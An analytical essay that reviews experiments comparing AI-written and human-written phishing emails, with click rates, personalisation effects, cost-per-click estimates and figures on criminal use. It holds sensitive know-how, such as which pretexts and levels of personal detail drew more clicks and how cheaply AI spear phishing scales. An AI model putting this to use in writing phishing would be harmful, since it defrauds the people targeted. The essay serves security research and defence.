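An expert-written phishing email still drew more clicks than an AI-written one in a 2023 experiment. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023) emailed a Starbucks gift-card offer to 112 people recruited around a university, with a different version for each of four groups. GPT-4's version drew clicks from 30–44% of its group, and a version written by experts drew 69–79%. The lower figure in each range counts everyone, and the higher one leaves out people who never answered a follow-up message and may not have been reading their email. The experts' version named the students' university and GPT-4's didn't, so the instructions given to the model may explain part of the gap.

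IBM got a closer result that year with about 1,600 staff at a health-care organisation. The human emails had a 14% click rate and ChatGPT's had 11%, according to the ABA Banking Journal. If half the staff received each kind, a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. VentureBeat's *IBM X-Force pits ChatGPT against humans* quotes Stephanie Carruthers, who led the test, as saying that her team needed about 16 hours to write a phishing email and ChatGPT needed five minutes. The time saved hardly matters for a mass email, because 16 hours spread over 800 recipients is only 72 seconds each.

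More recent tests have found AI and human phishing emails about equally effective. Czybik and colleagues sent mass emails to staff at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, and 4.1% clicked on the human-written email and 3.7% on the AI-written one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their review of earlier work includes a test by Bethany and colleagues on 9,129 people at another university, in which AI emails also did as well as human ones.

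### How much personalisation adds

The Braunschweig experiment, which Czybik and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, is also the best evidence on personalisation. It covered 7,741 employees. The researchers found public information about 4,010 of them, and an automated system wrote individual emails for most of that group. People checked the emails only to remove inappropriate content, which affected four emails.

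The researchers report that AI spear phishing "almost triples" the click rate, from 3.9% for mass emails to 10.0%. But the two rates come from rather different groups of people. Most recipients of mass emails were staff with no public information about them, and these staff clicked less on mass emails than their colleagues did. More of the emails sent to them also bounced, so some of their accounts may have been out of use. The table separates the groups, combines the human and AI mass emails, and counts only emails that arrived.

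| Public information about the recipient | Clicked a mass email | Clicked an AI spear-phishing email |
|---|---|---|
| None found | 112 of 3,106 (3.6%) | Not sent |
| Least | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) |
| Medium | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) |
| Most | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) |

Among people with public information about them, 5.9% of those sent mass emails clicked, compared with 10.4% of those sent AI spear phishing, an increase of about three-quarters. (The published 10.0% is a share of emails sent.) Since few of these people received mass emails, the true ratio between the two rates could be from about 1.25 to 2.5.

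Some of that increase may come from the pretexts. The mass emails were a password reset and a survey invitation, while the personalised ones were mostly conference invitations, offers of collaboration and other academic requests. Even an unpersonalised conference invitation might have fooled more people than the password reset, which closely resembled emails the university had used in earlier training.

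Surprisingly, personalisation added almost nothing for the people with the most public information (bottom row of the table). They don't seem to have been more careful in general, since they clicked mass emails about as often as the others. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models handled long profiles badly, paraphrasing them and drifting off the subject. This is plausible, but their measurements support it only weakly, since the typical email to this group reused 17% of the words in the person's profile, compared with 18% for the other two groups.

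*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 180 American workers who were shown emails written by GPT-4o at four levels of detail, from the name of the person's workplace up to a colleague and a shared project. With each extra level, the odds of a participant saying they would open the link rose by 28%, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. But details that were wrong, vague or out of place made participants suspicious. All of them knew the emails were simulated and had no real link to click, so the survey is better evidence about what makes an email believable than about how many people would fall for it.

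### AI and human spear phishing

GovTech's test had no hand-written spear phishing. For the Braunschweig experiment, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote to 100 randomly chosen staff, spending five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing. Of the 99 emails that arrived, 24 (24.2%) drew a click, compared with 10.4% for the AI. With so few emails, the human's true rate could be from about 17% to 34%, all well above the AI's rate. The pretexts were similar because the human used the same invented senders as the AI.

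The result still depends on a single writer, and another expert might have done much better or worse. Czybik and colleagues used small local models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, to protect staff privacy and to imitate an attacker who avoids online services. In a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models. The researchers treat the human's 24.2% as an upper bound for more advanced models, but I know of no reason why those models couldn't exceed what one person achieved with seven minutes of work.

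 The university had also warned all staff about the exercise a week before it began, which probably lowered every click rate in the experiment.

Heiding and colleagues reported a tie in their 2026 paper, using stronger models. They randomly divided 101 recruits into four groups. The percentages they give correspond to these counts:

| Email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scam email, toned down to pass spam filters | 3 of 26 (12%) |
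| Written by human experts | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Fully automated AI | 14 of 26 (54%) |
| AI with human help | 14 of 25 (56%) |

Both AI groups clearly beat the ordinary scam email. The tie with the experts is much less certain, because with groups this small, the AI could be nearly 30 percentage points better or worse. The researchers chose a sample size to detect large effects, which isn't enough to establish that two methods are equally good.

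The tie also doesn't show that AI personalises as well as a person, because the experts wrote one email for the whole group. It was an invitation to a research project, broad enough to suit everyone, with each recipient's name added. The AI's emails drew on each person's work and interests. So a well-chosen mass email did about as well as individual AI emails, at least among two dozen people from similar backgrounds. A formatting mistake may have helped the experts, though the numbers are too small to show that it did. In 11 of their 24 emails, the link ran on through the rest of the text, and eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 who received the email as intended.

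Human help made no measurable difference to the effectiveness of the AI's emails. The researchers edited 48% of the texts in the human-assisted group, mostly by changing a word or two. GovTech's operators had to correct much more serious errors in GPT-3's drafts.

### Hoxhunt's claim and newer models

Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, announced in *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) that its AI had overtaken its human red teams. Hoxhunt sells the AI agent it tested, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

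| Round | Clicked human emails | Clicked AI emails |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| November 2024 | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| March 2025 | 2.25% | 2.78% |

Hoxhunt reports that AI improved by 55% relative to humans between 2023 and 2025, but this is because the click rate for human-written emails nearly halved while the rate for AI-written emails fell slightly. Hoxhunt switched from simple ChatGPT prompts to a more elaborate agent after the first round, and acknowledges that the 2023 rates are not directly comparable with later ones.

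The rise between the last two rounds is more interesting because the human rate barely moved. The AI's final lead was about half a percentage point. Each round included 70,000 AI emails, so chance is less of a concern than how Hoxhunt defined an AI email. One of the agent's two tasks was to improve attacks that people had already written, so some of its success was due to the red teams.

The academic field tests used models that were out by early 2025. Stronger models have appeared since, so the results probably understate what the best models of late 2026 could do. *Engineered Persuasion* and *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) both point out that live tests are hard to justify ethically. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* asked participants to rate how suspicious AI-written and real phishing emails looked, instead of sending the AI's emails to the people they targeted.

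### Why the click rates differ so much

| Test | Recipients | Human email | Human rate | AI rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2023 | Recruits | Mass | 69–79% | 30–44% |
| IBM, 2023 | Health-care staff | Mass | 14% | 11% |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2026 | Recruits | Mass | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues, mass | University staff | Mass | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| Czybik and colleagues, spear | University staff | Individual | 24.2% | 10.4% |

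Much of the spread in click rates comes from differences in who received the emails. The recruits in both of Heiding's experiments had supplied information about themselves and signed up to receive emails, which the researchers described as targeted marketing, so they were more or less expecting emails that matched their interests. The Braunschweig staff had completed phishing training and had just received a warning. A 54% click rate among recruits therefore doesn't mean that half the staff of an ordinary company would click on AI phishing emails.

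Comparisons within a row are safer, but even those can be inconclusive in a small test. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, showed each of 25 people six text messages by GPT-4 and six by students with some phishing instruction. Participants said they would click 28% of the AI's messages and 21% of the students'. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from a 2.9-point lead for the students to a 16.3-point lead for the AI. GovTech's exercise A also had 25 people, but each received only one mass email of each kind.

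The subject of the text messages made a bigger difference than whether an AI or a human wrote them. Participants said they would click 38% of the messages about their jobs, compared with 19% of those about hobbies and 17% of those based on their social media posts. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons in which the AI and human emails have different pretexts.

### Time and cost

AI saves far more work on spear phishing than on mass emails. Heiding and colleagues spent about 34 minutes per person researching four people and writing to them manually. Checking and correcting the AI's work took under three minutes, and the fully automated version cost about four cents per email. At Braunschweig, the AI took 45 seconds of computing time and cost three cents per email, while the human took seven minutes. These figures exclude the cost of building the system, which Heiding and colleagues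 put at 260 hours of work, or about $16,000.

The Braunschweig AI's emails were worse than the human's, but they cost less per click. The human spent seven minutes on each email and had a 24.2% click rate, so each click took about 29 minutes of work. At $2.25 an hour, the global average wage that Heiding and colleagues use, each click cost about $1.08, compared with 29 cents for the AI. At American wages, the human's cost would be over $16 per click. Writing by hand would still be better for targeting one particular person, but not for an attacker who would settle for any of 3,000 employees.

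Heiding and colleagues' own estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable is less convincing. Their model assumes that human experts spend 30 minutes on each recipient, although in the experiment the whole group received the same text. Thirty minutes divided among 24 people is 75 seconds each, close to the one minute assumed for an automated email. The researchers argue that a shared text would work less well on a larger and more varied group, which is reasonable, but they didn't test it. They also had no data on how often a click makes money for a criminal, so they used conversion rates from legitimate marketing.

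### Evidence of criminal use

Some figures that appear to describe criminal campaigns probably come from that experiment. Microsoft has published a 54% click rate for AI-automated phishing, against 12% for standard attempts. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* attributes these numbers to Microsoft's Digital Defense Report 2025, along with the claim that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. All three figures match Heiding and colleagues' results. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) refers to a "450% increase" in click-through rates. Going from 12% to 54% is a 350% increase. If the 450% figure comes from these rates, it is based on a few dozen recruits.

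The same Microsoft article describes Tycoon2FA, a subscription service for criminals that generated tens of millions of phishing emails. This is first-hand evidence of the scale of the business, but it doesn't show that AI-written emails get more clicks.

Estimates of how much phishing is AI-written vary widely. Hoxhunt put the share at 0.7–4.7% of the phishing emails that got past filters in 2024, and cites a 12% figure for 2025 from Mimecast, another security company. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-written phishing, cites an industry report in which 82.6% of the phishing emails analysed showed signs of AI use, though this may include emails that AI only helped with. All these estimates depend on recognising AI text, which is unreliable.

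The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report on 2025. It received 22,364 such complaints, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. Most of the losses, $632 million, came from investment scams rather than phishing, as iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports. Chen and colleagues cite losses of just over $10.3 million from phishing that involved language models. Reported losses from all phishing and spoofing in 2025 were $215.8 million, so if the two figures are comparable, AI-related phishing accounted for about 5% of that total.

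The real share could be considerably higher, because a complaint counts as AI-related only if someone noticed or suspected AI. In the text-message pilot by Francia and colleagues, people identified the AI's messages no more accurately than chance.
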